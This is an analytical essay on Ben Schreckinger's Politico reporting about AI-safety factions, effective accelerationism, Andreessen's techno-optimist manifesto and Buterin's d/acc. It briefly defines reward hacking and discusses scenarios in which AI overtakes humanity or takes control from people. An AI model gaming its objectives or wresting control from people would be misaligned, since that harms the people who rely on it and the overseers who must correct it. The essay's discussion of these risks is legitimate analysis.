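# Ben Schreckinger's Politico reporting on effective accelerationism and techno-optimist politics

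## Who is Ben Schreckinger, and how did he divide up the AI debate in 2023?

Ben Schreckinger is a political reporter at Politico, the Washington news organisation. In 2023 he wrote about artificial intelligence for its emerging technology newsletter, Digital Future Daily. Congress and the White House were first forming views on the subject, and several groups wanted their attention. AI safety advocates called for more caution because advanced systems could cause catastrophic harm. Other researchers thought the problems AI was already causing were more urgent. A third group, the followers of effective accelerationism (often written e/acc), which had begun online in 2022, wanted companies to develop technology, above all AI, as fast as possible and with little regulation. Effective accelerationism overlapped with techno-optimism, the broader view that technology and markets solve most human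 problems. The investor Marc Andreessen published the best-known statement of that view in October 2023.

Schreckinger's article "Inside the AI culture war", published on 15 May 2023, describes the factions in the AI debate but does not mention the accelerationists.

### A political reporter on the technology beat

Schreckinger was a political reporter before he covered AI. Hachette Book Group's page *Ben Schreckinger* lists him as a national political correspondent at Politico. Before that, he was a campaign reporter covering Donald Trump's rise, wrote for Politico Magazine and was GQ's Washington correspondent.

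By early 2023 he was writing issues of Digital Future Daily, with cryptocurrency among his subjects. He covered technology as a political reporter, focusing on who had influence and who was about to lose it. In January, Schreckinger (2023), in *2023's crypto characters to watch*, asked who would become the crypto industry's public face now that Sam Bankman-Fried was under indictment and his exchange, FTX, had collapsed. In April he wrote an issue from Miami about its Bitcoin-promoting mayor, Francis Suarez. He was still writing the newsletter in August, when Schreckinger (2023), in *The case for more AI in politics*, reported a Republican digital strategist's view that AI had already arrived in campaigning and people had not noticed.

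That was also the newsletter's purpose. In a staff memo that Talking Biz News reproduced, Politico's global managing editor, Sudeep Reddy, credited the editor Steve Heuser as its "architect" and praised it for widening Politico's coverage of power and emerging industries. The team in May 2023 was Schreckinger, Heuser, Derek Robertson, Mohar Chatterjee and Benton Ives. CTIA, the wireless industry's trade association, sponsored the 15 May issue and used the space to urge Congress to restore the Federal Communications Commission's power to auction radio spectrum, which suggests that the newsletter's readers were people involved in federal policy more than the general public.

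### Three terms

AI safety, as the term is used here, is research and advocacy aimed at preventing advanced AI from causing catastrophe. The field's scope is disputed. *What Is AI Safety?* (2025) observes that people often define the field as covering only, or mainly, catastrophic harms from future systems, and argues against drawing a sharp line between those harms and lesser ones. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, trace the field to the writers Nick Bostrom and Eliezer Yudkowsky, and then to a research agenda, *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, that turned their worries into engineering problems. One of these is reward hacking, in which a system scores well on its stated objective in a way its designers did not want.

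An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of permanent, drastic damage to humanity's future. Bostrom, who did most to popularise the term, includes disasters that leave people alive but are as grave as extinction, while the researcher Andrew Critch uses it only for extinction, as *The Need for Better Terminology in Discussing Existential Risks from AI* (2020) explains.

Effective altruism is a movement that uses evidence and reasoning to do the most good, and it has supplied AI safety with much of its money and staff. It has also supplied a moral argument for the work, since effective altruists, as Roytburg and Miller note, treat reducing existential risk as a long-term moral priority. Schreckinger described them more harshly in May 2023, as members of "the utilitarian movement sponsored by Sam Bankman-Fried". Utilitarianism, the doctrine that the right act is the one that produces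 the most welfare overall, has plainly influenced the movement, but people can be effective altruists without holding it. Bankman-Fried was also only one of the movement's rich donors. Readers new to effective altruism would have learned of it through its link to him, when he was under indictment and Schreckinger had been covering him in January.

### The two camps

Schreckinger (2023) wrote *Inside the AI culture war* on the eve of a Senate hearing with Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI. Robertson (2023) covered the hearing for the newsletter three days later, in *The one big problem Washington faces on AI*. Schreckinger gave people preparing for the hearing the discouraging news that the experts who had thought most about AI's risks had split into two camps and were sniping at each other on Twitter and in the press.

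One camp, as Schreckinger described it, studies current and imminent harms, such as systems that perpetuate bias against marginalised groups. The other fears that future AIs could work against humanity in ways nobody can stop. People in the first camp call the second "old, white and out of touch" and say it worries about science fiction while real people face unfair prison sentences and biased screening of job applications. People in the second camp say the first puts a fairly narrow set of issues ahead of humanity's survival.

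The newsletter had little room for the arguments behind both charges. Roytburg and Miller call the first one the distraction argument: talent, money and attention are finite, so devoting them to improbable future disasters leaves less for people whom AI is harming now. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) analyzes this argument step by step. It questions whether talk of existential risk causes the effects that critics blame on it, such as hype and investment. It also points out that many people who worry about extinction worry about present risks too, which strengthens the case for oversight today.

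*Reconciliation Between Factions Focused on Near-Term and Long-Term Artificial Intelligence* (Baum, 2018) gives the clearest account of the reasoning behind the second charge. Seth Baum, who directs the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute and was one of Schreckinger's interviewees, starts from the premise that all lives count equally. Because future lives could far outnumber present ones, anything that might redirect the whole future outweighs nearly everything else, even if it is unlikely and centuries away. Baum finds it ironic that opposition to racial bias rests on the same principle of equality that leads some people to set racial bias aside.

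Schreckinger first describes the first camp as researchers working on current risks, but partway through the piece he calls it "the social justice camp", which is a much smaller group. Baum had called the near-term side "presentists" and included people working on military robots, self-driving cars and unemployment, along with most ordinary AI engineers. One of his examples is Andrew Ng, who compared worrying about advanced AI to worrying about overpopulation on Mars. Ng's objection is that the fear is premature, which is not a culture-war argument, so the headline works only with the narrower label. Schreckinger also calls the social justice camp "a younger, more diverse crowd" without citing a source or a figure.

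Schreckinger had better support for the claim that the quarrel was getting worse. In March 2023, more than 1,000 technology leaders and researchers signed an open letter asking laboratories to pause work on the most advanced systems, according to the New York Times, as quoted in Platformer's *The AI industry really should slow down a little*. *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) recounts that critics said the letter dwelt on speculative risks and disregarded harms the industry was already causing. Then Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of the field, left Google to warn about AI. Some complained that he had not backed female colleagues, including Timnit Gebru, who had raised concerns about bias there years before. Hinton answered that Gebru's concerns "weren't as existentially serious".

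### The people who wanted peace

The experts in Schreckinger's third group thought the camps had more in common than either would admit. Carina Prunkl, of Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI, told him there was "a lot of common ground" and that more engagement across the disciplines would be useful. According to Schreckinger, the group mainly argued that research on immediate problems such as bias will probably yield tools for dealing with the larger dangers later.

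Stephen Casper, then a doctoral student at MIT, told Schreckinger that there should be no inherent trade-off between approaching AI cautiously and making it just. He said the sudden public attention to AI "just turns the volume up on everything." Casper had explained his case against a trade-off in more detail on the Effective Altruism Forum. He argued that making self-driving cars safe requires better anomaly detection, which matters for any powerful system. He also argued that dealing with discriminatory AI requires legal definitions of harm and routes to compensation, and that the resulting bureaucracy would create obstacles for riskier systems too. He thought AI safety people were losing allies they needed by dismissing near-term work.

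Some of the forum's readers disagreed. One replied to Casper that the people worth influencing were the technophiles building AI, who saw many near-term researchers as "annoying scolds and culture warriors", so existential safety people should keep their distance from those researchers. Schreckinger had described camps that didn't understand each other, but this commenter understood the other camp well enough and saw an advantage in not being associated with it.

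People had argued for reconciliation before 2023. Baum (2016) did so in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, and Stephen Cave and Seán ÓhÉigeartaigh, in *Bridging near- and long-term concerns about AI*, called the perceived disconnect between the two sets of issues a mistake. Schreckinger's three named interviewees came mostly from one side of the divide. Baum runs an institute devoted to global catastrophes, Casper was arguing on the effective altruists' forum, and Prunkl was at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, a centre known for its long-term focus, when she co-wrote the 2020 paper that Schreckinger mentions. He quotes no named bias researcher calling for reconciliation. Hinton, in a one-line retort, is the only named person from either camp who argues its case.

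Schreckinger described Prunkl's paper as being "on the divide". It is closer to a paper against the divide. Prunkl and Whittlestone (2020), in *Beyond Near- and Long-Term*, argue that the labels run together four separate choices:

- whether to study current AI systems or much more advanced ones;
- whether to look at immediate effects on society or distant ones;
- whether to favour well-understood problems or speculative ones;
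- whether to give priority to harms of extreme scale.

Each is a matter of degree, and the answer to one doesn't determine the answers to the others. For instance, the question of whether injustices from today's algorithms could lead to irreversible inequality concerns both present technology and the far future. Prunkl and Whittlestone warn that the idea of two opposed camps leads researchers to misread each other. Their example is Oren Etzioni, who argued against Bostrom by citing a survey in which experts did not expect superhuman AI soon, although Bostrom's argument did not depend on that timing. One of Schreckinger's main sources had therefore already published an objection to the way he categorized her.

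### What the anonymous researchers said

Schreckinger granted researchers anonymity so that they could talk frankly about "the vicious world of academic politics". They described a small community gathered in a few college towns such as Oxford and Berkeley. They said that people in existential risk circles there often share houses and date one another, and that it is hard to see past the factional dispute.

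One woman said that people in the social justice camp often envy the existential risk camp's lavish funding and press coverage. She also found many existential risk researchers absurdly literal-minded, and recalled asking one to turn off a light and ending up in a long fight about the pros and cons of turning off lights at night. One man said his mental health had improved after he muted a few of the loudest voices on Twitter, including Yudkowsky and Gebru.

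These accounts are decent evidence that some insiders found the atmosphere unpleasant, and junior academics have obvious reasons not to say so on the record, but they can't show how common any of it was. The light-switch story is one person's version of one conversation, with no reply from the other party. The remark about envy is weaker evidence, since it attributes a motive to a whole group and the reader can't tell which side the speaker was on. Readers could at least check the part about money. Five months later, Fortune (2023) discussed Politico's reporting on how Open Philanthropy, a funder close to effective altruism, had gained influence in Congress.

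### Schreckinger's verdict and the political analogy

Schreckinger gave his own view in one sentence of the piece, writing that both sides "have very persuasive points" and that "the feud is sabotaging an effective AI response". The first is a reasonable conclusion for a reporter to draw after talking to people. The second is a claim about cause and effect in government, and he offered little support for it beyond the thought that leaders who do not know what to worry about cannot know what to do. He cited no official confused by the quarrel and no measure delayed by it. Prunkl's own version was much milder.

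However, Congress may not have needed the feud to end before it acted. People can back the same rule for different reasons, which lawyers call an incompletely theorised agreement. *Bridging the gap*, which puts the "gulf" between the communities in quotation marks, proposes making AI policy through such agreements. For example, someone worried about biased hiring software and someone worried about extinction could both support an audit requirement.

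The comparison with national politics is partly right. *Measuring the Machine* (2026) accepts that money and competition contribute to the divide, but calls it simplistic to blame them alone. The two communities are also socially separate. Roytburg and Miller analysed 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community. People who seldom work together find it easy to caricature each other. But the same analysis found that 51% of authors with at least two papers had used the vocabulary of both fields, so membership of a camp is looser than membership of a political party.

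Open hostility is much rarer, at least in print. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) gathered 3,555 papers, about half from each field, and had a language model score how far each one engaged with the other field and combined the two. They classed 95.4% as disengaged. Of the remaining 163 papers, 72 coexisted politely with the other side, 59 tried to build bridges and 32 were confrontational. People are more polite in academic papers than on Twitter, so these figures don't rule out a nasty row in the spring of 2023. They do suggest that the row was limited to a loud minority, which fits with one researcher finding relief by muting a handful of accounts. Indifference was more common than hostility, so a culture war is a poor model for how the two fields related.

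The analogy also obscures what the two sides disagree about. Prunkl and Whittlestone list some of these disagreements: whether we owe more to people alive now than to future generations, whether to prioritize the worst off, how fast AI will advance, and whether anyone can usefully prepare for systems that do not yet exist. Learning that one camp is young and diverse and the other is old and white does not help a congressional aide judge any of these questions.

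Both of Schreckinger's camps think AI is dangerous and differ over which danger comes first, so someone who thinks the real mistake would be to slow down fits neither. The closest the issue comes to including such a person is an item in its closing list of links, where "a leading VC" (a venture capitalist) offers a case for how government should shape AI. Other journalists soon counted the camps differently. Three weeks later, Meyer (2023), in *The A.I. safety debate isn't just polarized*, told Fortune's readers that the belief in an existential threat was competing with at least two other extreme positions. A year later, *The AI safety fog of war* (2024), an issue of Schreckinger's old newsletter, described nonprofits with links to AI companies staffing congressional offices, and lawmakers facing a "morass of competing interests and ideologies".

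In Schreckinger's May 2023 story, Baum advised the two factions to scrutinise each other less and companies such as Microsoft and Google more. "Trying to unite people around a common enemy," he said. "That works sometimes." Five years earlier, he had wanted to replace the old factions with two new ones, "intellectualists", who would develop AI for its own sake, and "societalists", who would develop it for its effects on society. He hoped that people from both old camps would become societalists, with the intellectualists as their opponents. Effective accelerationists fit neither plan. They are a movement, not a company, and they believe that faster AI is itself the benefit to society. Baum's definition would therefore make them societalists, in the same faction as the people they were arguing against.

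## What did the effective accelerationists argue against AI safety advocates?

Effective accelerationists think that holding AI back is the dangerous choice. They argue that civilisation naturally grows by using more energy and intelligence, and that the chance of AI causing extinction is negligible. They also argue that many competing AIs are safer than a few under central control, and that regulation mainly protects large companies. In October 2023, Marc Andreessen argued that slowing AI would cause deaths that AI could have prevented, which he called a form of murder.

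### How the movement began

The earliest known statement of effective accelerationism is a May 2022 newsletter by four people writing under the Twitter names @BasedBeffJezos, @bayeslord, @zestular and @creatine_cycle. Julia Steinberg, who profiled the movement for The Free Press in December 2023, traced it to late-night audio discussions on Twitter, also in May 2022. The first discussions drew fewer than ten listeners, but some were drawing 10,000 by the time she wrote.

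The founders explained the movement's origins in a Twitter discussion with Andreessen in March 2023, recorded in a rough transcript, diyhpl.us' *twitter spaces bayeslord v. pmarca* (2023). Beff Jezos said they chose the name because effective altruism was popular and "we decided to troll them a bit". Bayeslord had a more serious motive. He had read a 2019 paper by Nick Bostrom and took it to recommend worldwide surveillance and a world government, and he feared that Sam Bankman-Fried's money would bring people with such ideas to power. Bostrom had argued only that civilisation might need such measures if some future technology made mass destruction easy.

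Bayeslord also said that keeping the doctrine short had helped it survive, because brief principles gave critics less to attack. He said he and Beff Jezos were too busy to write 50,000-word rebuttals for LessWrong, the forum where many AI safety advocates debate. The doctrine's brevity makes it hard to say what an effective accelerationist is committed to believing.

The Irish Times (2023) reported that by September 2023 Andreessen and Garry Tan, who runs the start-up incubator Y Combinator, had added "e/acc" to their profiles. In December Forbes identified Beff Jezos as Guillaume Verdon, the founder of an AI hardware start-up called Extropic, according to Fortune (2023). Tan had invested in the company. While still anonymous, Verdon had told the March audience that he wanted to build AI on "completely different substrates", free of the existing chip supply chain. His listeners couldn't have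 known that he had a company to promote. That is a good reason to look closely at the arguments, though it doesn't refute anything he said.

### The argument from physics

*Notes on e/acc principles and tenets*, which Verdon, writing as Beff Jezos, published with bayeslord in July 2022, begins with thermodynamics. The physicist Jeremy England proposed that matter with an outside source of energy tends to rearrange itself to absorb more of it. Verdon infers that the universe favours futures in which matter captures more free energy, meaning energy that can do work, and converts it into entropy, or disorder. Life does this well because it makes copies of itself. Intelligence helps living things find resources, and companies and states combine the intelligence of many people. Capitalism moves resources towards the most useful organisations, so Verdon calls it a form of intelligence too. He concludes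 that people should follow the "will of the universe" and help civilisation grow faster.

The last step doesn't follow, because a physical tendency, even if it is real, is not a reason to want anything. A reader commenting under the notes illustrated this with a doctor who refuses to treat a woman's cancer because the nutrients in her body will feed younger organisms. Verdon needs a separate reason to value energy use, and he can't get it from physics.

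The founders were also inconsistent about whether anyone could stop the process. In their summary, they wrote, "You cannot stop the acceleration". Yet in the March discussion, bayeslord called proposals to license the training of AI models a "massive risk" to it, and thought chip-making was especially fragile. It is more believable that the process can be stopped. Nielsen (2023), in *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, points out that people have been quite good at giving up dangerous technologies such as asbestos and the pesticide DDT, even when industries were profiting heavily from them.

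Verdon's notes also help explain why he is calm about extinction. He writes that the movement has "no particular allegiance to the biological substrate", and calls himself a post-humanist who expects intelligence to leave biological bodies in order to reach the stars. He would see machines replacing people as closer to a succession than a disaster. He adds that people need not worry about intelligent machines without consciousness, because conscious ones would outcompete them. He gives no evidence for this, which is a serious gap if machines are to succeed humanity.

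Andreessen, by contrast, says that technology serves people and that people will always be its masters. So the movement's founder and its richest supporter disagree about whether human survival matters in itself, which is most of what AI safety advocates worry about.

Émile Torres, a critic of both effective accelerationism and effective altruism, argued in Truthdig's *‘Effective Accelerationism’ and the Pursuit of Cosmic Utopia* that the two movements have nearly identical visions of the future. On an imaginary five-foot map of ideologies, Torres puts them an inch apart, with AI ethics three feet away. That would place the accelerationists right next to the existential risk camp in Schreckinger's May 2023 article. Torres is right that people in both movements hope for a vast civilisation in space. They disagree about what could prevent it, so they give governments opposite advice.

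The founders opposed basing the pace of AI development on fear, but they did not oppose all safety work. According to *Tech Strikes Back*, a sympathetic New Atlantis essay by Nadia Asparouhova, Bayeslord complained about being told otherwise and called "reliability engineering" valuable.

### Competition against central control

Verdon's case for competition draws on Fisher's fundamental theorem of natural selection, from biology. As he states it, the average fitness of a population rises at a rate proportional to the variance in fitness among its members. He argues that companies, cultures and AI models likewise improve faster when people try more varied approaches. In his view, regulators prefer less variety because uniform things are easier to control, and they rely on models of society too simple to predict the effects of their rules. He gave Covid as an example, saying that American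 states tried different policies and could learn from one another, while China committed the whole country to one.

Bayeslord also argued that if a few companies keep powerful models to themselves, anyone who builds a similar model for a bad purpose has a large advantage over a society that has never dealt with one, whereas releasing models widely gives everybody time to adapt. Verdon expected many specialised models to do better than a single general one, and millions of teams to beat a few hundred researchers in San Francisco.

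The argument works when failures are local. If one company goes bankrupt or one state adopts a bad policy, others can learn from the mistake. But selection needs survivors, so Fisher's theorem is no reassurance about a mistake that kills the whole population. Verdon admitted that more variance brings "more potential for downside" and then moved on to the upside, but his disagreement with AI safety advocates is about the downside.

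He and Andreessen had a stronger argument about power. Andreessen compared people who want to plan AI's future from San Francisco or Oxford with communist intellectuals, who promised power to the people and kept it for themselves. The comparison is rude, and few people who want safety tests want to run the world. Still, a body that decided who may build advanced AI would have great power, and its supporters ought to explain who would restrain it.

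On regulation, Andreessen cited the European Union's privacy law, the GDPR, which he said had strengthened the large companies it was meant to control. Antonio García Martínez, a technology founder, told The Free Press that big firms use AI safety as an excuse to keep start-ups from competing. The argument has some merit, because much of the cost of complying with a rule is the same for any company, and a large one can pay it more easily. But lawmakers can exempt small developers, and a rule that helps Google may still prevent an accident. Andreessen and Tan also invest in start-ups for a living, so they have a financial interest in which rules Congress passes.

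### Andreessen's manifesto

In the March discussion, Andreessen said he was unsure whether he counted as "a full effective accelerationist". He thought economic stagnation had been society's main problem since the 1970s, and that without growth, politics becomes a fight over fixed resources. *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (Andreessen, 2023), published on 16 October, expanded this into about 5,000 words, much of it in sentences that begin "We believe".

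Andreessen calls AI "a universal problem solver" and wants intelligence and energy to increase each other without limit. He wants to raise everyone's energy use to the rich world's level, then multiply it by a thousand. He writes that AI could prevent deaths from car crashes, pandemics and friendly fire in war, so "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He calls preventing the AI that would have saved those people "a form of murder".

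James Pethokoukis (2023), in *Critics of Marc Andreessen's Techno-Optimist Manifesto fail basic economics*, defended the economics of the manifesto, which journalists had called an apology for unrestrained capitalism. He argued that adding more workers or machines brings diminishing returns, so long-run income growth has to come from better technology. That is standard economics, and the journalists he quotes were careless about it. But most technologies that raised incomes could not have killed everyone, so the history of growth can't settle whether AI could. Pethokoukis also gives government a bigger role than Andreessen does, particularly in paying for basic research.

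In the manifesto, Andreessen lists enemies that he says are bad ideas and not bad people, but he later describes the people who hold those ideas as captured by resentment and rage. He puts "existential risk" first among the names for what he calls a six-decade "demoralization campaign", ahead of others such as "sustainability", "tech ethics" and "risk management". He traces many of the ideas behind the campaign to communism.

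Gary Marcus, an AI entrepreneur and critic, responded to this part of the argument by writing, "I am a techno-optimist, too," as Jones (2023) reported in *Silicon Valley rushes to save the case for techno-optimism*. Marcus said that optimists should work on the risks so that the benefits arrive, without "casting those who recognize those risks as the enemy". In *Marc Andreessen’s ‘Techno-Optimist Manifesto’ is both political and utopian, despite his denials*, Meyer (2023) conceded that a few people see no good in AI, but complained that Andreessen had attacked everyone whose views fell between theirs and his own. Meyer argued that risk management can help people choose a route to the abundance that Andreessen wants.

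They were right about the list, but a bigger flaw than its rudeness is that Andreessen includes existential risk among his enemies without arguing anywhere in the manifesto that AI cannot cause extinction. He had tried to argue this in June 2023, in *Why AI Will Save the World*, on the grounds that a machine is not alive and so has no wish to kill anyone. AI safety advocates think a machine could cause extinction without wishing to kill anyone. Liron Shapira, an entrepreneur who donates to safety work, told The Free Press, "Whatever goal it has, if it's much smarter than you, it will beat you."

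In place of footnotes, Andreessen lists 56 "patron saints" for readers to study. The list puts Twitter handles first and is alphabetical by first name, so Beff Jezos and bayeslord aren't at the top because of rank, but including them shows that he wanted to be associated with the movement. Other saints include the economist Friedrich Hayek, the accelerationist philosopher Nick Land and the fictional character John Galt. Bertrand Russell is also listed, although he spent much of his later life warning that nuclear weapons could end the human race.

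Andreessen also writes that techno-optimism is "a material philosophy, not a political philosophy", with supporters on the left and the right. An informal Twitter poll mentioned in The New Atlantis partly supports his claim about supporters, since accelerationists divided about evenly between left and right. Pethokoukis likewise thinks the important division is between "Up Wing" people, who welcome growth and risk, and "Down Wing" people, who accept limits.

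But a view can be political without belonging to a party. Dave Karpf, who studies digital politics, called the denial "ludicrous" in *Parsing the Political Project of Techno-Optimism* (2023), an essay for Tech Policy Press. He argued that techno-optimists have long wanted low taxes on venture capital gains and little regulation of the companies that investors own. He found it comic that Andreessen counts regulatory capture among his enemies, when Andreessen's own firm had just announced that it would fund candidates who shared its views on technology. Meyer argued more simply that the direction of a society's progress is always a political matter. Karpf and Meyer have the stronger argument, since the manifesto condemns central planning and universal basic income, and its author was due at a Senate forum on AI eight days later, as Axios' *Civilization depends on more AI, Marc Andreessen says*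 (2023) noted.

### Does slowing AI cost lives?

Meyer answered the murder claim by asking whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in science and medicine, and what Andreessen had to say about the lives that AI might end. The first question is too hasty, because the pause proposed in the March 2023 open letter would have covered any system more powerful than GPT-4. Doctors and scientists use general systems too, so a long pause probably would delay some treatments. The second question is more important, and some simple arithmetic helps answer it.

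The following numbers are only an illustration. Suppose that delaying AI by a year costs one million lives, because cures and safer cars arrive a year late. Suppose the delay also reduces the chance that AI kills all eight billion people now alive. The delay breaks even when the lives it is expected to save equal the lives it costs:

8,000,000,000 × reduction in the chance of extinction = 1,000,000

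The reduction has to be 1 in 8,000, or 0.0125 percentage points. For someone who thinks the chance of extinction is 10%, the year would have to lower it to 9.9875%.

Andreessen could object that one million is too low. About 60 million people die each year from all causes, and if AI would have prevented all of those deaths, the break-even point would be 0.75 percentage points. Many AI safety advocates would still accept that trade, and counting future generations, as Baum does, would make them more willing to accept it.

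The word "murder" adds nothing to the calculation, and safety advocates could use it too. If slowing AI is murder when a million people die as a result, then so is speeding it up in a way that adds 0.0125 percentage points to the chance of extinction.

Anyone who thinks the total chance of extinction is below 0.0125%, or about one in 8,000, can reject the delay on these numbers. It would lose more lives than it saves, because no delay can remove more risk than there is. The accelerationist argument is therefore much stronger if the risk is negligible, meaning below that threshold, than if it is merely small. Verdon's thermodynamics and Andreessen's remark that machines are not alive are far too weak to support such a low estimate.

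The better accelerationist reply is that delay does not lower the risk, because engineers learn how AI goes wrong by building and using it and would learn little in a year without new systems. Delay might even raise the risk. To enforce it, governments would have to monitor who owns advanced chips and how they use them, and bayeslord feared that this would end in a "panopticon", a society under constant surveillance. A permanent world tyranny would be an existential catastrophe by Bostrom's definition, so the accelerationists were making an argument about existential risk here, despite what Andreessen's list said about the term.

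The real disagreement is over whether a year of caution would lower or raise the chance of extinction. Two people who disagree about this can reach opposite conclusions even if they accept the same death toll from delay and the same 10% chance of extinction. Making the death toll ten times larger only moves the break-even point to 0.125 percentage points. To settle the matter, they would have to find out whether safety researchers can use the extra time well, and whether governments can limit AI without gaining powers that they never give back.

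### Buterin's middle position

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, wrote *My techno-optimism* (2023), which Fortune (2023) described as a 10,000-word response to Andreessen. He agreed that technology had done far more good than harm and that even a decade's delay would have "incredibly high" costs. But he made an exception for AI, arguing that most inventions are tools, while AI is a new kind of mind that could overtake people and become the planet's dominant species. He argued that AI might cause human extinction. Even if people survived, they might live as something like pets, because societies that let machines make decisions would outcompete those that insisted on human control.

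That last step uses the accelerationists' own argument about competition but reaches a much more pessimistic conclusion. Nielsen thought it plausible but overstated, because computers have beaten people at chess for years and there is still no sign that they will replace humans in the world championship.

Buterin shared the accelerationists' distrust of central control. He feared that AI would let a tiny elite watch and govern a whole country, and he objected to plans for saving the world that give a small group "extreme and opaque power". He proposed d/acc instead, where the "d" can stand for defensive, decentralised, democratic or differential. He wanted people to speed up technologies that make it easier to protect than to attack, such as vaccines and secure software, and to be more careful with the rest. He gave the example of Switzerland, which is hard to invade and easy to trade with,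 and has kept an unusually free and decentralised government.

Bayeslord had wanted to release powerful models widely so that everyone could adapt. Buterin saw that this helps only if defenders gain more from the technology than attackers do, and he wanted people to work on making that true. In January 2025, he restated this position in *d/acc* (Buterin, 2025) and repeated his worry that badly built superintelligent AI could bring doom or a permanent loss of human control.

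His plan has a gap too. Buterin says profit-seeking companies will not automatically choose the right technologies, but Nielsen notes that he doesn't specify how to change the market so that they would. Defences also take time to build. If AI improves quickly, somebody may have to slow it down while they catch up, and Buterin would then face the question of whom to trust with that power, which he hoped to avoid.

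## How were techno-optimists presented to Washington readers, and did the picture hold?

In November 2023, Schreckinger described the effective accelerationists as one of Silicon Valley's odd intellectual movements. Over the next year, other Politico articles treated techno-optimists as a lobby, and then as part of Donald Trump's coalition. Those articles were right that techno-optimists would have great influence over AI policy in the White House, but gave little hint of how much trouble the same people would have with Congress, state legislators and the public.

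### The firing of Sam Altman

OpenAI's board dismissed Altman on 17 November 2023. Three days later, in *Washington watches as West Coast nerds fight for future of AI*, Schreckinger (2023) told readers that what looked like a business dispute was wrapped up in "an ideological schism". He wrote that most of the directors sympathised with effective altruism, while Altman was more optimistic about AI and kept releasing more powerful systems. He added that the firing had made Altman a hero to "yet another Silicon Valley intellectual movement", the effective accelerationists, who wanted to speed up disruptive change and thought technological progress was inevitable.

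Schreckinger wrote little else about the accelerationists. He quoted a line from one of their manifestos but quoted no accelerationist by name, and he did not report their objections to AI safety advocates. A congressional aide would have learned that they wanted AI to develop faster, but not that they feared central control of it or thought the risk of extinction was negligible. He treated them as a subculture with no lobbyists or demands, and used them mainly as a contrast to the effective altruists.

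Altman was an odd hero for the accelerationists. Schreckinger reminded his readers that in May Altman had told the Senate he would accept reasonable regulation, even licensing of the most powerful systems. Bayeslord had called licensing a "massive risk" only two months before that testimony. The accelerationists probably cheered for Altman because of who had fired him. Fortune (2023) reported that Andreessen posted "E/acc!" on the Saturday after the dismissal and shared a thread about "Doomer people", a derogatory term for those who fear an AI catastrophe.

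Schreckinger compared the two movements to the Mensheviks and Bolsheviks, rival Russian Marxists who looked alike from a distance but whose quarrel decided the fate of nations. The comparison answered readers who thought the rivalry too silly to follow well, and it fits Torres's view that the two movements are closely related. But the Bolsheviks had a party and soon an army, while the accelerationists had no seat on OpenAI's board and watched the dispute there from outside. The directors' public explanation for removing Altman was that he had not been consistently candid with them, a complaint about honesty rather than ideology. Schreckinger did warn that the details were still unclear.

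Schreckinger also made fun of the people involved. Emmett Shear, whom the board chose to replace Altman, appears as a wizard in Yudkowsky's Harry Potter fan fiction, and Schreckinger wrote that AI's big debates "can be hard to distinguish from fantasy literature". Shear's appearance in a story has no bearing on whether people could lose control of AI. In May, Schreckinger had thought the people who feared this had persuasive points.

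The newsletter gave a different explanation the next day. Robertson (2023), in *Altman, Musk, and concentrated power in tech*, argued that OpenAI's crisis showed how much power a few founders had over technologies that shape society. He noted that Elon Musk had co-founded OpenAI with Altman, and that Shear was a visiting partner at Y Combinator, which Altman used to run. Samuel Hammond, an economist at the Foundation for American Innovation, told Robertson that OpenAI had a "cultish and borderline messianic employee culture", citing the staff's willingness to resign with Altman.

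Robertson's explanation fits the outcome better. Altman returned as chief executive within days because most of his staff had threatened to leave and Microsoft had offered him a job. Neither the threat nor the offer depended on anyone's philosophy. Schreckinger had suggested that the botched firing might help effective altruists win the broader argument by showing Washington the strange conditions in which companies were developing AI, but a year later that looked wrong.

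### A lobby with Beff Jezos on its board

In March 2024, the movement gained a Washington organisation when Brian Chau, a researcher based there, launched the Alliance for the Future, a nonprofit allowed to lobby. It blamed stagnation for America's greatest problems and proposed unrestricted open source AI, meaning AI whose code or trained models anyone can download and adapt. Beff Jezos sat on its board.

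When Digital Future Daily interviewed Chau that month, he declined to call the group effective accelerationist. He said the accelerationists had positions on the meaning of life, whereas he was "more of a practical person". He had good reason to distance the group from the movement, since few members of Congress would want to defend the "will of the universe" to their constituents. But the group had put the movement's founder on its board, so the two can't be entirely separate.

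Chau's case was also easier to defend than Verdon's physics. He pointed out that "AI" covers a wide range of statistical methods, so lawmakers who have only ChatGPT in mind may also regulate logistics and data analysis. He thought it wrong to burden the innocent majority of users to catch a few bad actors, but said he would support, or at least not oppose, a law that targeted the bad actors and barely affected anyone else. He also believed that the First Amendment protects the code and data of open models and probably their weights (the numbers a model learns in training), though he admitted that lawyers disagree more about the weights.

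His point about scope is a fair warning to anyone drafting a bill, but it is a weaker argument against AI safety advocates, who mostly want rules for the few most powerful systems. His test for a good law also assumes that the harm comes from bad users. Many safety advocates worry about systems that do harm nobody intended, which punishing bad actors would not prevent.

Chau expected AI to attract a broader political coalition than cryptocurrency had, because people could see AI being useful in their own lives. This was a reasonable guess in 2024, but it turned out to be badly wrong.

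The newsletter's writers were wary of both sides. In May 2024, *The AI safety fog of war* reduced the debate to two "equally Manichean views", each dividing the world into good and evil. In one, rich developers scare regulators with invented dangers so that new rules will shut out smaller competitors. In the other, reckless engineers are bringing on a technological apocalypse. The first is close to what Andreessen and García Martínez believed. The newsletter was now presenting it to Washington readers as one of the two main positions in the debate, whereas six months earlier Schreckinger had given the accelerationists about a paragraph.

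### What the technology leaders wanted

In April 2024, Politico (2024) published a sceptical essay about technology leaders who thought they could do better than Washington. It answered Matthew Kaminski, Politico's editor-at-large, who had contrasted Silicon Valley's confidence with the exhaustion of American politics. The essay drew on the history of innovation, including the internet, which the federal government commissioned to make its nuclear command system more resilient. A few Texans who wanted to break IBM's hold on the market did much to put computers in people's homes. Andreessen himself developed the Mosaic web browser at the University of Illinois. None of these people set out to remake society, and many relied on public money or institutions.

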